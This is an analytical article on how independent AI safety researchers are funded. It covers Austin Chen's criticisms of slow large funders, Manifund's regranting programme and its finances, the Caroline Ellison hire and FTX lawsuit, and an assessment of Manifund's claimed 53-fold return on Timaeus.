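# Austin Chen on funding gaps for independent AI safety researchers

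## Who Austin Chen is and how independent AI safety researchers are funded

Austin Chen is a software engineer and entrepreneur who runs Manifund, a small non-profit that passes donors' money to charitable projects. Many of these are in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Chen worked at Google and then at Streamlit, a software start-up, before co-founding Manifold, a prediction market where users trade on the outcomes of future events. Manifund grew out of Manifold after the blogger Scott Alexander asked the company in early 2023 to build a site for a round of small forecasting grants. That site became manifund.org. All three of Manifold's founders, including Chen, have since left the company.

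Most of the donors and applicants discussed here have some tie to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Since 2023, Chen has argued that the movement's large funders poorly serve people who do AI safety research without a salary from a company, a university or an established charity.

### How an independent researcher gets paid

Independent researchers rely on successive grants. They send a funder a proposal requesting a specific sum, which pays for some months of work, and apply again when the money runs out. When Manifund launched its main grant programme in 2023, it expected to be most useful to individuals and organisations seeking $1,000 to $200,000. In the discussion under that announcement, Chen estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of salary after tax. At that rate, $5,000 covers about two weeks to a month.

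The work can be modest. Manifund published the case for one project in which a researcher would write a scholarly review of a field he had studied for his master's thesis, using a database of papers he had collected. The review was meant to introduce machine-learning researchers to the field.

Under US tax law, donors who want a deduction, or whose money is already in a donor-advised fund (an account reserved for charitable giving), need to give through a registered charity rather than directly to a researcher. Manifund is such a charity, which is a good part of why it is useful. In comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Chen explained that this status limits how much Manifund can send each year to the class of non-profits that may lobby freely. One advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, was asking for as much as $400,000. Chen felt able to commit at least $50,000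 of Manifund's yearly limit, provided the group raised as much through the site.

AI has recently made proposals very easy to write. Chen, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Austin, wrote there in autumn 2026 that Manifund now runs submissions through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, because it receives so many poor AI-written ones. He disclosed that he had personally invested $10,000 in Pangram. He also described a Chinese-speaking student whose AI-written proposal put him off at first, but who received a small grant after a longer exchange. A filter alone would have missed that student, but the exchange took time that a grantmaker handling large sums might not spend on a small grant.

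### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, cites a public database of grants to report that the organization gave roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety. Some single grants exceed $10 million.

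Jacobin cites the totals as evidence that AI safety is about the least neglected problem there is, and adds that the AI company Anthropic has gone public at around $1.5 trillion. This overlooks the people Chen has in mind, who work alone on short grants. Hardly any of an AI company's market value reaches them, and a foundation can spend $490 million in a year without reading many requests for $5,000.

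The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes many small grants to individuals who work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. In a comment on Manifund's 2023 announcement, Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the fund, said that its members score each proposal and fund those with an average score above a threshold. He agreed with Chen that many small grants don't need this much review.

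In a 2023 organisational update, however, the LTFF's parent body, EA Funds, reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the LTFF's budget over the previous year and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. The chairs of the LTFF and of a sister fund had both joined an Open Philanthropy team. EA Funds had moved over $35 million the year before, across four funds that also covered animal welfare and global health. The LTFF may rely less on Open Philanthropy today, but researchers who applied to both in those years were, to a fair extent, asking for money from the same source.

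The third funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), makes grants in periodic rounds and relies on several recommenders to judge applications. When Manifund started its own grants in 2023 and published everything about them, it advised people with sensitive projects to try the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead, so these were evidently the standard funders.

The list of funders is growing. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, invites applications to a newer one, Lightcone Commons, and suspects that the loose, fast grantmaking of 2022 has come back. Much larger sums may follow, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*).

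### Chen's argument and its model

Chen's case against this system is that a few large funders control most of the money, take a long time to decide, and rarely look at small requests, and that a small grant that arrives quickly is worth more than its size suggests. The full argument is spread across posts and comments, some only a few lines long, and he puts some parts more strongly than others. In 2023 he wrote that "the user experience of EA grantmaking has been awful to date", referring to the speed of replies and the amount of feedback as well as the software. Manifund's announcement made a milder claim about speed, that the world would be better off if good projects could start a few weeks or months sooner.

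The remedy draws heavily on the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. The fund ended when the exchange collapsed that November. It pioneered regranting, in which a donor gives chosen people budgets to grant to others, and by Manifund's count it distributed about $100 million over the programme's six months. Manifund adopted regranting and began with about $2 million.

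Manifund dropped the Future Fund's practice of keeping regrantors' identities private. It names the regrantor and the recipient, publishes the sum and the reasoning, and lets any donor add to a regrantor's budget. In November 2026, in a comment under Young's post, Chen still respected the motive for secrecy, which was to avoid distorting the community around the money, but thought the secrecy "maybe didn't really work". Young had heard of groups of friends who performed for regrantors, and of one regrantor who favoured people they found attractive. Young presents these stories as hearsay, but if they are true, people worked out who held the money despite the secrecy.

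### Manifund's finances

Chen has a stake in the argument. Manifund's income comes mainly from a 5% fee for matching projects with donors, so it earns more when donors choose it over the organisations he criticises. By Chen's account, Manifund has never had a grant from Coefficient Giving or most other philanthropic funders, so he is also criticising organisations that have not funded it. However, he has never taken a salary from Manifund. His stake does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

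Other EA funders contributed smaller grants to the first regranting round, and one of EA Funds' four funds has supported Mox, the coworking and events space that Manifund runs in San Francisco.

In the autumn 2026 comments, Chen estimated that Manifund had moved about $10 million in a year with two full-time staff. The fee would bring in $500,000 if it applied to all of that money. Manifund held between $6 million and $8 million, but most of it sat in donors' accounts or belonged to particular subprojects. Chen put the net unrestricted assets at about $400,000, enough for three to six months. Mox was the main drain on Manifund's money. In March, Manifund had projected in its newsletter, *The Fox Says* (2026), that Mox would cost $1.5 million in 2026 and bring in $1.4 million, and had asked donors for $450,000.

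Chen calls Manifund "but a minor player" in effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for long-term risks came to nearly fifty times what Manifund moves in a year. He thinks Manifund matters more among AI safety projects at their first stage, though even there it is not the biggest funder.

### The Ellison hiring and the FTX lawsuit

Donors who keep money in a Manifund account trust a very small organisation with it. On 11 September 2026 Chen announced that one of its two full-time staff was Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, who had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud there. She had started a work trial in July and gone full-time in August, dealing with Manifund's users as "Carol" in those two months. The announcement, Chen and Carol's *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (2026), contains an apology for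 the pseudonym, described as a "minor deception", though Chen still endorsed having used it.

Some of Chen's reasons were personal. He liked Ellison's writing, believed in redemption, and felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given Manifold seed money and paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. The practical reasons were that Manifund needed capable people and Ellison knew finance. She had already built a tool that found several misregistered transactions in Manifund's database, in the five to six figures.

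Critics replied within hours. Cate Hall wrote of "truly terrible judgment" that would damage other EA organisations as well as Manifund. A commenter using the name Electrace argued that nearly all the stated reasons were personal, and that building such a tool was the least one should expect of anyone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

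Chen had faced a similar complaint before. In 2023 an anonymous commenter objected that his partner, by then his wife, had a $50,000 budget to give away and no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that he had checked her hiring with Manifund's board of advisers, that the two of them held budgets mainly to test their own site, and that anyone could inspect her grants and her code. In 2026 he again asked people to judge Manifund by its published output. Open records let outsiders check the work afterwards, but they don't show how Chen picks people, which is what both sets of critics were asking about.

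The most significant response came from Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a central organisation in the movement. Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, quotes Robinson as writing that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust, and that Manifund had not earned trust as a responsible steward of that community. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform in its programmes for the foreseeable future, including recruiting booths at its events. Toon calls this a ban, but in the quoted passages Robinson refers only to CEA's own programmes and does not tell anyone to stop donating. Chen called CEA's steps "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He had already written on X that the affair might be "lights out for Manifund".

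Manifund hired Ellison while FTX's bankruptcy estate was suing it, which Piancey thinks casts doubt on Chen's judgement. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) follows the case through the court filings. In March 2022 Manifold applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to pay for a programme in which successful traders on its site chose charities to receive donations. The estate, which recovers money for FTX's creditors, wants that money back. It sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024, then added Manifund's legal entity to the suit in July 2025 and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000.

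Chen answers that the $500,000 was a grant, not an investment, and that most of it has gone where it was meant to go. Manifund ran the programme for about two years. The largest recipients were the charity evaluator GiveWell (about $61,000), the LTFF (about $38,000) and the research group Rethink Priorities (about $27,000). Chen says Manifund offered to return what was left. He points to Lightcone, another EA-linked group, which received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and eventually returned about $1.7 million.

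The size of the claim is awkward for donors because the full demand is nearly four times Manifund's unrestricted assets, and even the original $500,000 exceeds them. Chen was considering a large personal donation to Manifund to help resolve the suit, and he opened a public poll on what to do. He worried that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it paid back everything.

Manifund had not shut down by late November 2026. Chen was still promoting events at Mox and debating regranting in public, and on 23 November Jacobin described Ellison as a recent addition to the staff. The lawsuit was unresolved when Chen last wrote about it, and he expected it might continue for months.

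## Chen's exchange with Open Philanthropy about small grants and slow decisions

On 28 October 2024, Chen published *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He used "homegrown" to mean projects whose creators had a good record in effective altruism or AI safety, for which $5,000 would be a meaningful sum, and which large institutions such as Open Philanthropy weren't already backing. The five funding requests ranged from $2,600 to $90,000. The projects included a podcast about values in effective altruism and a documentary on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Chen had given $10,000 to the documentary himself.

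Another came from Gavin Leech, a forecaster and researcher who founded the research group Arb. In 2023 Leech and a collaborator had summarised every live project in AI safety, with its staff, funding and outputs. They tried to raise money for it afterwards but failed, so the work went unpaid. Leech now wanted to update the summary. In his Manifund proposal, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, he offered donors three versions. For $8,000 he would do 80 hours of work and produce a bare update. For $13,000 he would check details more carefully, and for about $17,000 he would add a section on academic work and a formal report for policymakers.

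Neel Nanda, a researcher with a Manifund budget to give away, covered the $8,000 minimum while Chen was still writing his post. The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy noticed it. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then commented under the post that the organization planned to recommend another $5,000 and that Chen had brought the opportunity to its attention. Open Philanthropy later listed the grant publicly as *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*.

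So a blog post got a project money from the funder that Chen had described as overlooking such projects. The episode is weaker evidence that the project would otherwise have been short of money. Before Putz commented on Manifund's site, Leech had announced there that a private donor would cover the remainder, asked people to stop sending money, and started work. Open Philanthropy may have decided before that, but the review would probably have gone ahead without its $5,000. Leech also had a well-received first edition to show donors, which a new researcher would not have.

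### Four reasons not to apply

Putz pointed out that Leech could have applied to an open call for "capacity-building" work, meaning training, events, media and other projects that bring people into the field or support those already in it. He worried that applicants didn't realise how broad the call was. Chen replied that he had been vaguely aware of the call, but it hadn't been obvious to him that Leech should apply.

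His first reason was that the call's examples of media work looked to him like outreach to the public, whereas Leech was writing for people inside the field. Putz basically agreed that the review wasn't a central example of what the call described, and said many of the projects his team funded were closer to the published examples.

Chen also had a rule of thumb that Open Philanthropy funded requests of $100,000 and up, because it had too few grantmakers to look at smaller ones. Under this rule, people asking for less should try the LTFF or its sister fund for community projects. Putz answered that his team made many grants below $100,000, far more than other teams at Open Philanthropy.

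Chen also objected to the form, which he guessed would take between three hours and two days, too much work for a small sum. Putz agreed that most people would spend longer on it than Leech had spent writing his description on Manifund, and that it was slightly long for a project of this size. But he thought the form was fairly lean given the range of projects his team funded, and that Leech could have finished it in far less than two days.

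Chen had understood that a decision would take three months. According to the form, Open Philanthropy expected to make most decisions in three months or less, and only applicants asking for over $500,000 should expect to wait three months or more. Putz guessed that Leech would have heard much sooner, especially if he had marked the request as urgent. Putz also wished that Open Philanthropy responded faster in general.

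Chen said he was "evidently wrong on all these points", since Open Philanthropy was going to fund the review, but this conceded too much. The grant showed that Open Philanthropy would fund this sort of work and would make a grant as small as $5,000. But it had found the project through Chen's post and contacted Leech itself, so nobody had tested how long the form took or how quickly applicants got an answer. In his next reply, Chen explained that he had rounded "3 months or less" to "about 3 months", a habit he had picked up from watching how organisations keep to the times they publish. He accepted that three months was reasonable for requests above $500,000.

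On grant size, the problem was mostly that applicants had the wrong idea of what Open Philanthropy would fund. An early version of *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the web page for the call, already offered "small grants to individuals" and advised anyone in doubt to apply. But Chen runs a funding site and still had the wrong idea, so a researcher working alone could hardly be expected to know better. Managers at the LTFF believed much the same as Chen. In late 2024 the fund told donors that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that people who needed less would not get funded there. Putz partly agreed with Chen about the form and the wait, so Open Philanthropy's practice was partly at fault on those points.

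Chen suggested two simple remedies. Open Philanthropy could publish some example grants with their sizes, and it could tell applicants how long the form takes, as EA Funds did. Putz promised to forward the feedback. Neither change had appeared on Coefficient Giving's 2026 version of the page. At least one newer funder, the Astralis Foundation, does give time estimates. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), it told applicants to expect the first form to take under an hour and a final decision to come within eight weeks, although most of its grants were to be $100,000 or more.

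### The argument for speed

Chen told Putz that Manifund emphasises moving money quickly "to almost a sacred level". He had learned this from the Future Fund, Fast Grants (which gave scientists quick money during the Covid pandemic) and living on grants himself. He argued that grantees who learn a month sooner that money is coming can often start hiring and working a month sooner. He added that even one day can matter immensely, and linked to 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for medical trials in which volunteers agree to be infected so that vaccines arrive earlier.

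The vaccine comparison doesn't fit most AI safety grants well. If a literature review is delayed by a month, readers lose about a month's use of it, which is a modest loss. Delay probably matters more because it affects who stays in the field. When EA Funds announced a new fund in 2026, it said it wanted to reply quickly because people who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD, or for a secure job in which they do less good.

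Chen's own example of delay was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2024 took about five months to decide on an application from his organisation and then granted it $90,000. He noted that the fund was changing its procedures that year and had previously taken two to three months. The application was for up to $1.2 million, so although the example is evidence of a slow funder, it is weak evidence of how funders treat small requests.

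In a hypothetical example of how a delay affects one person, a researcher has enough savings for three months, applies for a grant on the first day, and would need about a month to find a job.

If the funder decides in one week, about as fast as Manifund has paid some grants, she still has almost twelve weeks of savings. If she is refused, she has time to apply elsewhere, even to a funder that takes two months. If the decision takes three months, it comes just as her savings run out. She has to start looking for a job after two months, before she knows the answer, and a refusal leaves her no time to try another funder. If it takes five months, she has either borrowed two months' rent or already taken a job, and an approval may no longer be of any use to her, however good her proposal is.

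She could protect herself by applying to several funders at once, though she would have to fill in more forms. Someone who already has a grant can also apply well before it ends, so a slow decision is a greater risk for a first-time applicant.

### What a quick decision gives up

Before the LTFF's managers voted on an application, one of them investigated it, often questioning the applicant and checking references. After the vote, the chair and outside advisers reviewed the result, and a legal review followed. A funder that decides within a week has to drop most of these steps.

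That may be a good trade for small sums. At the $100 an hour Leech was charging, ten hours of checking would cost $1,000, a fifth of a $5,000 grant. But grantmakers also check for dishonesty, conflicts of interest and projects that could do harm, and missing one of these can do damage much larger than the grant.

Quick grantmakers often rely on people they trust instead. Chen admitted in his post that he knew little about the merits of one of the five projects, a $6,400 study of the inner workings of language models. He listed it because its supervisor, Joseph Bloom, was a past Manifund grantee who had impressed him. Relying on trusted people is sensible, though it favours applicants who already know one of them.

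As a compromise, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers speculation grants, which let chosen people pay applicants before the slower evaluation has finished. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), some of these early payments exceeded the amounts the fund's recommenders eventually settled on, by about $590,000 in total. That total gives some idea of how often quick and slow judgements differ, though not all of it was a mistake, since the recommenders could be wrong too.

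### Why the established funders took so long

Chen was partly right that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to review more requests. In 2023 a single programme officer ran its grants for technical AI safety research, and held off launching open calls because one person could not have kept up with the applications. Peter Favaloro, who later built a team for this work, agreed in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers, partly due to the difficulty of hiring technical ones, had limited its technical funding for a year or two.

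Favaloro also offered an alternative to Chen's explanation. He wrote that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. If good projects are that scarce, faster decisions would mostly get money to mediocre ones sooner. I don't think this settles the matter, because researchers who believe a funder will ignore them don't write to it, and Putz's team learned of Leech's review only because Chen had publicised it. But Favaloro was talking about technical research, so one overlooked literature review doesn't refute him.

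In 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for proposals for technical work, expecting to spend about $40 million. Applicants began by submitting only 300 words. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy promised to respond to these within two weeks and to try to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. This largely addressed Chen's complaint about forms. However, typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million, so even the low end was ten times what Arb had received. The call closed to new applications that April, apart from a grace period with a higher bar.

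The LTFF did specialise in small requests, and it had too few staff for a different reason. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, described the problem in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Most of its managers worked on them for three to ten hours a week, alongside other jobs. The fund had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which gave it many more deadlines to track. The collapse of FTX then increased the number of applicants. The median response took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited a very long time. Bergal apologised, accepted a fair share of the blame, and changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadlines.

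Complaints continued, with one applicant describing a four-month wait and unanswered emails, and another critic noticing that the website still promised a reply within eight weeks. One LTFF manager called the criticism very fair and told donors that Manifund was probably faster. A colleague objected that the same complaints were common about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and doubted that Open Philanthropy was generally any quicker. EA Funds also posted newer figures for all its funds together, with a mean of 25 days and a median of 20 for people who had applied in the previous 90 days. That sample could not include anyone who had already waited four months, so the figures don't help much in judging the worst delays, which people were complaining about.

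In late 2024, the LTFF defended its role by saying it was one of the few funders of early-stage researchers outside the big AI laboratories. It wanted some safety researchers to be free to criticise those laboratories without worrying about their next job. The fund estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. If it split that sum between newcomers and established researchers, it could support five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers. It regarded this as close to the minimum worth having. The LTFF also made the fair criticism that applicants on Manifund have no guarantee that anyone with money to give will evaluate their proposals.

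### Decision times in 2026

*Closing the LTFF* (2026), written by one of the fund's managers, explains that the LTFF was closing partly because other funders had since entered the field and its managers had other valuable work to do. Another reason was that even small grants could be complicated to make. Paying individuals rather than organisations could be legally complex, and these unusual grants had taken up a disproportionate amount of time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

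Its applicants now have two main places to apply. EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund, which will typically make grants below $150,000. The fund aims to answer quickly, but refused to publish a target response time until it could commit to one, and warned that the first few months would be slower.

The LTFF also passed most of its live applications to Lightcone Commons, where funders share applications and split the cost of grants. According to its founder, Oliver Habryka, in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), applications for the first round closed on 22 August, recommendations were due by 22 October, and further rounds were to follow about every three months. Someone who applied a day late would wait around five months for an answer, and the funders then have up to two months to pay. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for urgent cases. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait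 for a charitable grant at more than six months, so AI safety funders may be no slower than other charitable funders, but a researcher with three months of savings could still run out of money while waiting.

When Rose and Bergal announced the call that Chen and Putz discussed, they expected Open Philanthropy to make most decisions within eight weeks. Coefficient Giving now expects to make most within three months. These are forecasts, so the change could mean slower decisions or just more cautious estimates.

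Individuals can get a faster answer through *Career development and transition funding*, another programme, where Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks and may go faster for people who need it. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and, where relevant, an academic transcript. This process is close to what Chen wanted for small requests, but the money is for study, internships and career changes. The capacity-building call is not primarily for direct research either, so an independent researcher who already works in the field and wants $5,000 to run some experiments doesn't fit neatly into either programme.

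## Manifund's regranting programme and what its early grants show

Through regranting, a researcher who wants $5,000 for experiments can get it if one person with a budget agrees. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023.

### How a regrant works

A donor gives money to Manifund and either picks the regrantors who will spend it or leaves that choice to Manifund. Some regrantors approach people whose work they already know, while others read the proposals that anyone can post on Manifund's site. When regrantors find a project they like, they choose a sum and publish their reasons for giving it.

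Manifund's staff then check that the project is genuine, legal and in line with the charity's mission. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, they also handle the grant agreement and the bank transfer, so independent researchers don't have to find a charity to sponsor them.

At its 2023 launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. Manifund (2025) reported that it could, when needed, get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. That week doesn't include the time a researcher spends getting a regrantor's attention.

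Manifund had raised $2.25m for 2025 when it announced that year's first ten regrantors. Each had at least $100,000 to give out, and Manifund had in mind grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind; Gavin Leech, whose literature review Nanda had helped fund; and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the programme, lists 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling about $5.1m. The mean grant is about $15,400, but most are smaller. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, half of the 146 grants were for about $6,000 or less, while six grants above $50,000 made up around a third of the money. One regrantor paid $600 so that someone could present a poster in Tokyo. Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent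 AI.

### The case for spreading decisions

Manifund's main posts on regranting have no named author, though Chen has defended the idea in comments. According to the posts, people who can approve a project alone will make more speculative grants than a committee, because an unusual idea needs only one supporter. In 2023, Chen agreed that grantmakers often benefit from working together, but he preferred to move faster on grants under about $20,000.

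Regrantors also know people whom large funders don't, including some who might never apply to them. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker thought it "preposterous" that one of the world's top experts on the subject, with projects nearly ready to start, was unsure whether he should ask for money. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m.

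Manifund also hopes that regranting will seed new independent organisations, so that talent doesn't collect inside AI companies or at charities that are good at fundraising. But it depends on AI company employees, who often decide who gets the money. By Manifund's own account, many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies.

Some donors ask why they should trust part-time grantmakers when full-time ones exist. Manifund (2026) answers that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible because people start with the best projects they know. But the argument compares an amateur's best ideas with a professional's worst, and the advantage shrinks each year unless the regrantor keeps meeting new people. Manifund's stronger point is that a foundation has to hire, train and manage its staff, whereas Manifund can give someone a small budget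 and increase it if the first grants go well.

Researchers seeking small grants in the 2025 cycle relied mostly on two regrantors. Of the 54 grants under $5,000, 40 came from Chen or from Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Three of the ten regrantors in the 2025 announcement don't appear in the list of grants. Ozzie Gooen had warned in 2023 that regrantors might not spend much of their money, and Chen called this one of his top concerns, but by June 2026 the programme had spent nearly all of its 2025 budget.

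At first, most of the money also came from one anonymous donor, who supplied $1.5m of the roughly $2m available in 2023 and nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets. Manifund chose those with $50,000. When a commenter complained that the regrantors lacked geographic diversity, Manifund's team agreed that the group was too centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area. The team said much of the frustration with existing funders came from how hard it was to get money without connections there. Having more people make funding decisions doesn't help much with this problem if they all know each other.

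### Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia

Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when Manifund gave him a $25,000 regrant in July 2023. He wanted to study the inner workings of AI models for another six months. A private donor soon added $25,000 to bring the project up to its minimum budget, so Manifund shares the credit for funding it.

Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library that helps researchers break a model's internal activity into parts they can interpret. He also worked with DeepMind on a related project, Gemma Scope. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

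Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 regrant that same month. The project began as an idea for a game and became a free platform for studying the insides of AI models. DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Its later funders include the LTFF and SFF.

These two grants fit Chen's argument best. Both were early and small, and one supported the kind of person he says large funders overlook. There is also fairly good evidence that they succeeded, because researchers outside Manifund chose to use the tools. It is harder to tell whether Bloom or Neuronpedia would have found funding elsewhere.

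### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's most ambitious claim is about Timaeus, a research group that began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability. This field studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team posted a proposal through Manifund's open call. Rachel Weinberg, a regrantor, offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepted, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023). Two more regrantors joined, bringing the total to about $143,000.

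In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation that received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund then asked in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. Chen and Ellison probably wrote the post, since a reader addressed its authors as "Austin and Carol". Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal repeats the result, but it has no byline and refers to Chen in the third person, so it is safer to credit the appeal to Manifund.

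The calculation credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32m. In 2023 Timaeus had raised $599,700, nearly all of it from Manifund's regrantors and a $455,000 grant from SFF. The return is the ratio of the two:

(20% × $160m) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6m, more than the $5.2m Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

Manifund says it treats all donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. If the share stays the same, Timaeus's implied value rises in proportion to the money it raises.

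The 20% is Manifund's judgement. It estimated that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from AISI, then lowered Timaeus's share in case much of the credit belonged to Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. That seems reasonably cautious, though an even lower share would be defensible, since Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving.

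According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108m of the $160m is guaranteed, and the other $52m depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. With the guaranteed part alone, the return falls to 36-fold and the stake to about $5.15m, slightly less than Manifund's regranting budget.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. When start-ups raise money, they usually issue new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. Suppose Timaeus had issued new shares amounting to 20% of the company in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Even on the full $160m, their $143,000 would have grown about 27-fold, to about $3.9m.

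A more serious problem is that the calculation measures how much money funders later gave, not how useful the research was. A start-up's valuation at least reflects the profits investors expect, whereas a grant is money that a funder has agreed to spend. Coefficient Giving has also been making larger grants. Most of its grants above $20m for global catastrophic risks date from this year, so part of the 53-fold growth comes from the funder becoming richer and bolder. Chen's complaint is also that large funders overlook good projects, so their later approval is weak evidence that a project was good.

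The evidence about the research itself shows nothing like a 53-fold success. Jesse Richardson, a Manifund employee, judged in 2025 that Timaeus had shown its approach was worth pursuing, though he said he was poorly placed to assess it. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund for four further projects and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that two of the projects led to papers, though partly in a different form than planned. The team never built the tool it had proposed for detecting hidden backdoors in models, and it didn't carry out the fourth project. This is an ordinary record for exploratory research that raised about an eighth of its budget.

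### Would Timaeus have found the money anyway?

The Timaeus team had already applied to SFF and another funder when it posted its first proposal. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) concludes that the team would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that Manifund helped it start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, agreed that Manifund had sped up the start by months, but was also "pretty sure" that its public support had helped persuade SFF and others.

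Chen's recollection lends some support to Richardson's view. He remembered a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which every regrantor thought each project was obviously good and waited for someone else to pay. If so many people saw its merits, another donor might well have funded Timaeus. A fair estimate of the regrant's value would therefore count the months it gained Timaeus and some increase in the chance of later funding, rather than a share of everything Timaeus went on to achieve.

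Manifund wants to turn such paper returns into real ones through an impact market, where later funders buy the credit for a project's results from its early donors. One reader suggested a simpler version, in which a large funder's grant repays the small funder who came first. Either scheme would reward funders for acting quickly. But if repayment depends on Coefficient Giving's approval, regrantors have a reason to back whatever they expect Coefficient Giving to like, and regranting would lose much of the independence that justified it.

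### Grants that fitted less well

Manifund chose its "top hits" after the fact. For its 2026 appeal, it asked an AI model to rank all its past regrants and listed six of the top eight. Manifund defends this by saying that a few great successes can justify many failures. That may be true, but a donor can't check it without knowing what became of the other projects.

Richardson's review is more useful because it also covers three grants that he thought were a poor fit for the programme. He had only recently joined Manifund and said he had low confidence in his views.

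In one early grant, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, for a new test of AI abilities. The proposal was confidential, so other donors learned little from it. Epoch already had funding from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more capable models.

Another was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent, but a donor who wanted to support the Center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old, and that an earlier grant of his, for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, was a fairer example.

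The last grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave still supported the grant because few such groups have had any influence in Europe and SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

Chen added that these weren't bad grants, only poor examples of what regranting does better than other methods. He noticed that they tended to be large grants to established organisations, each made by a single, very busy regrantor. The three totalled $550,000, nearly three times as much as the three grants Richardson praised most. Manifund's best evidence for regranting comes from small early grants, but much of its money has gone to other kinds of grants.

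Richardson praised the regrants for Leech's review, which were among the favourites, but Nanda, who had made one of them, was less convinced. The review's new edition came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the first. Leech never produced the report for policymakers, and the spare money went towards the next edition.

### Adverse selection

When a regrantor finds an unfunded project that looks promising, better-informed funders may have already turned it down for good reason. *Select examples of adverse selection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this worry but also listed advantages of having more funders, such as wider networks and competition on speed.

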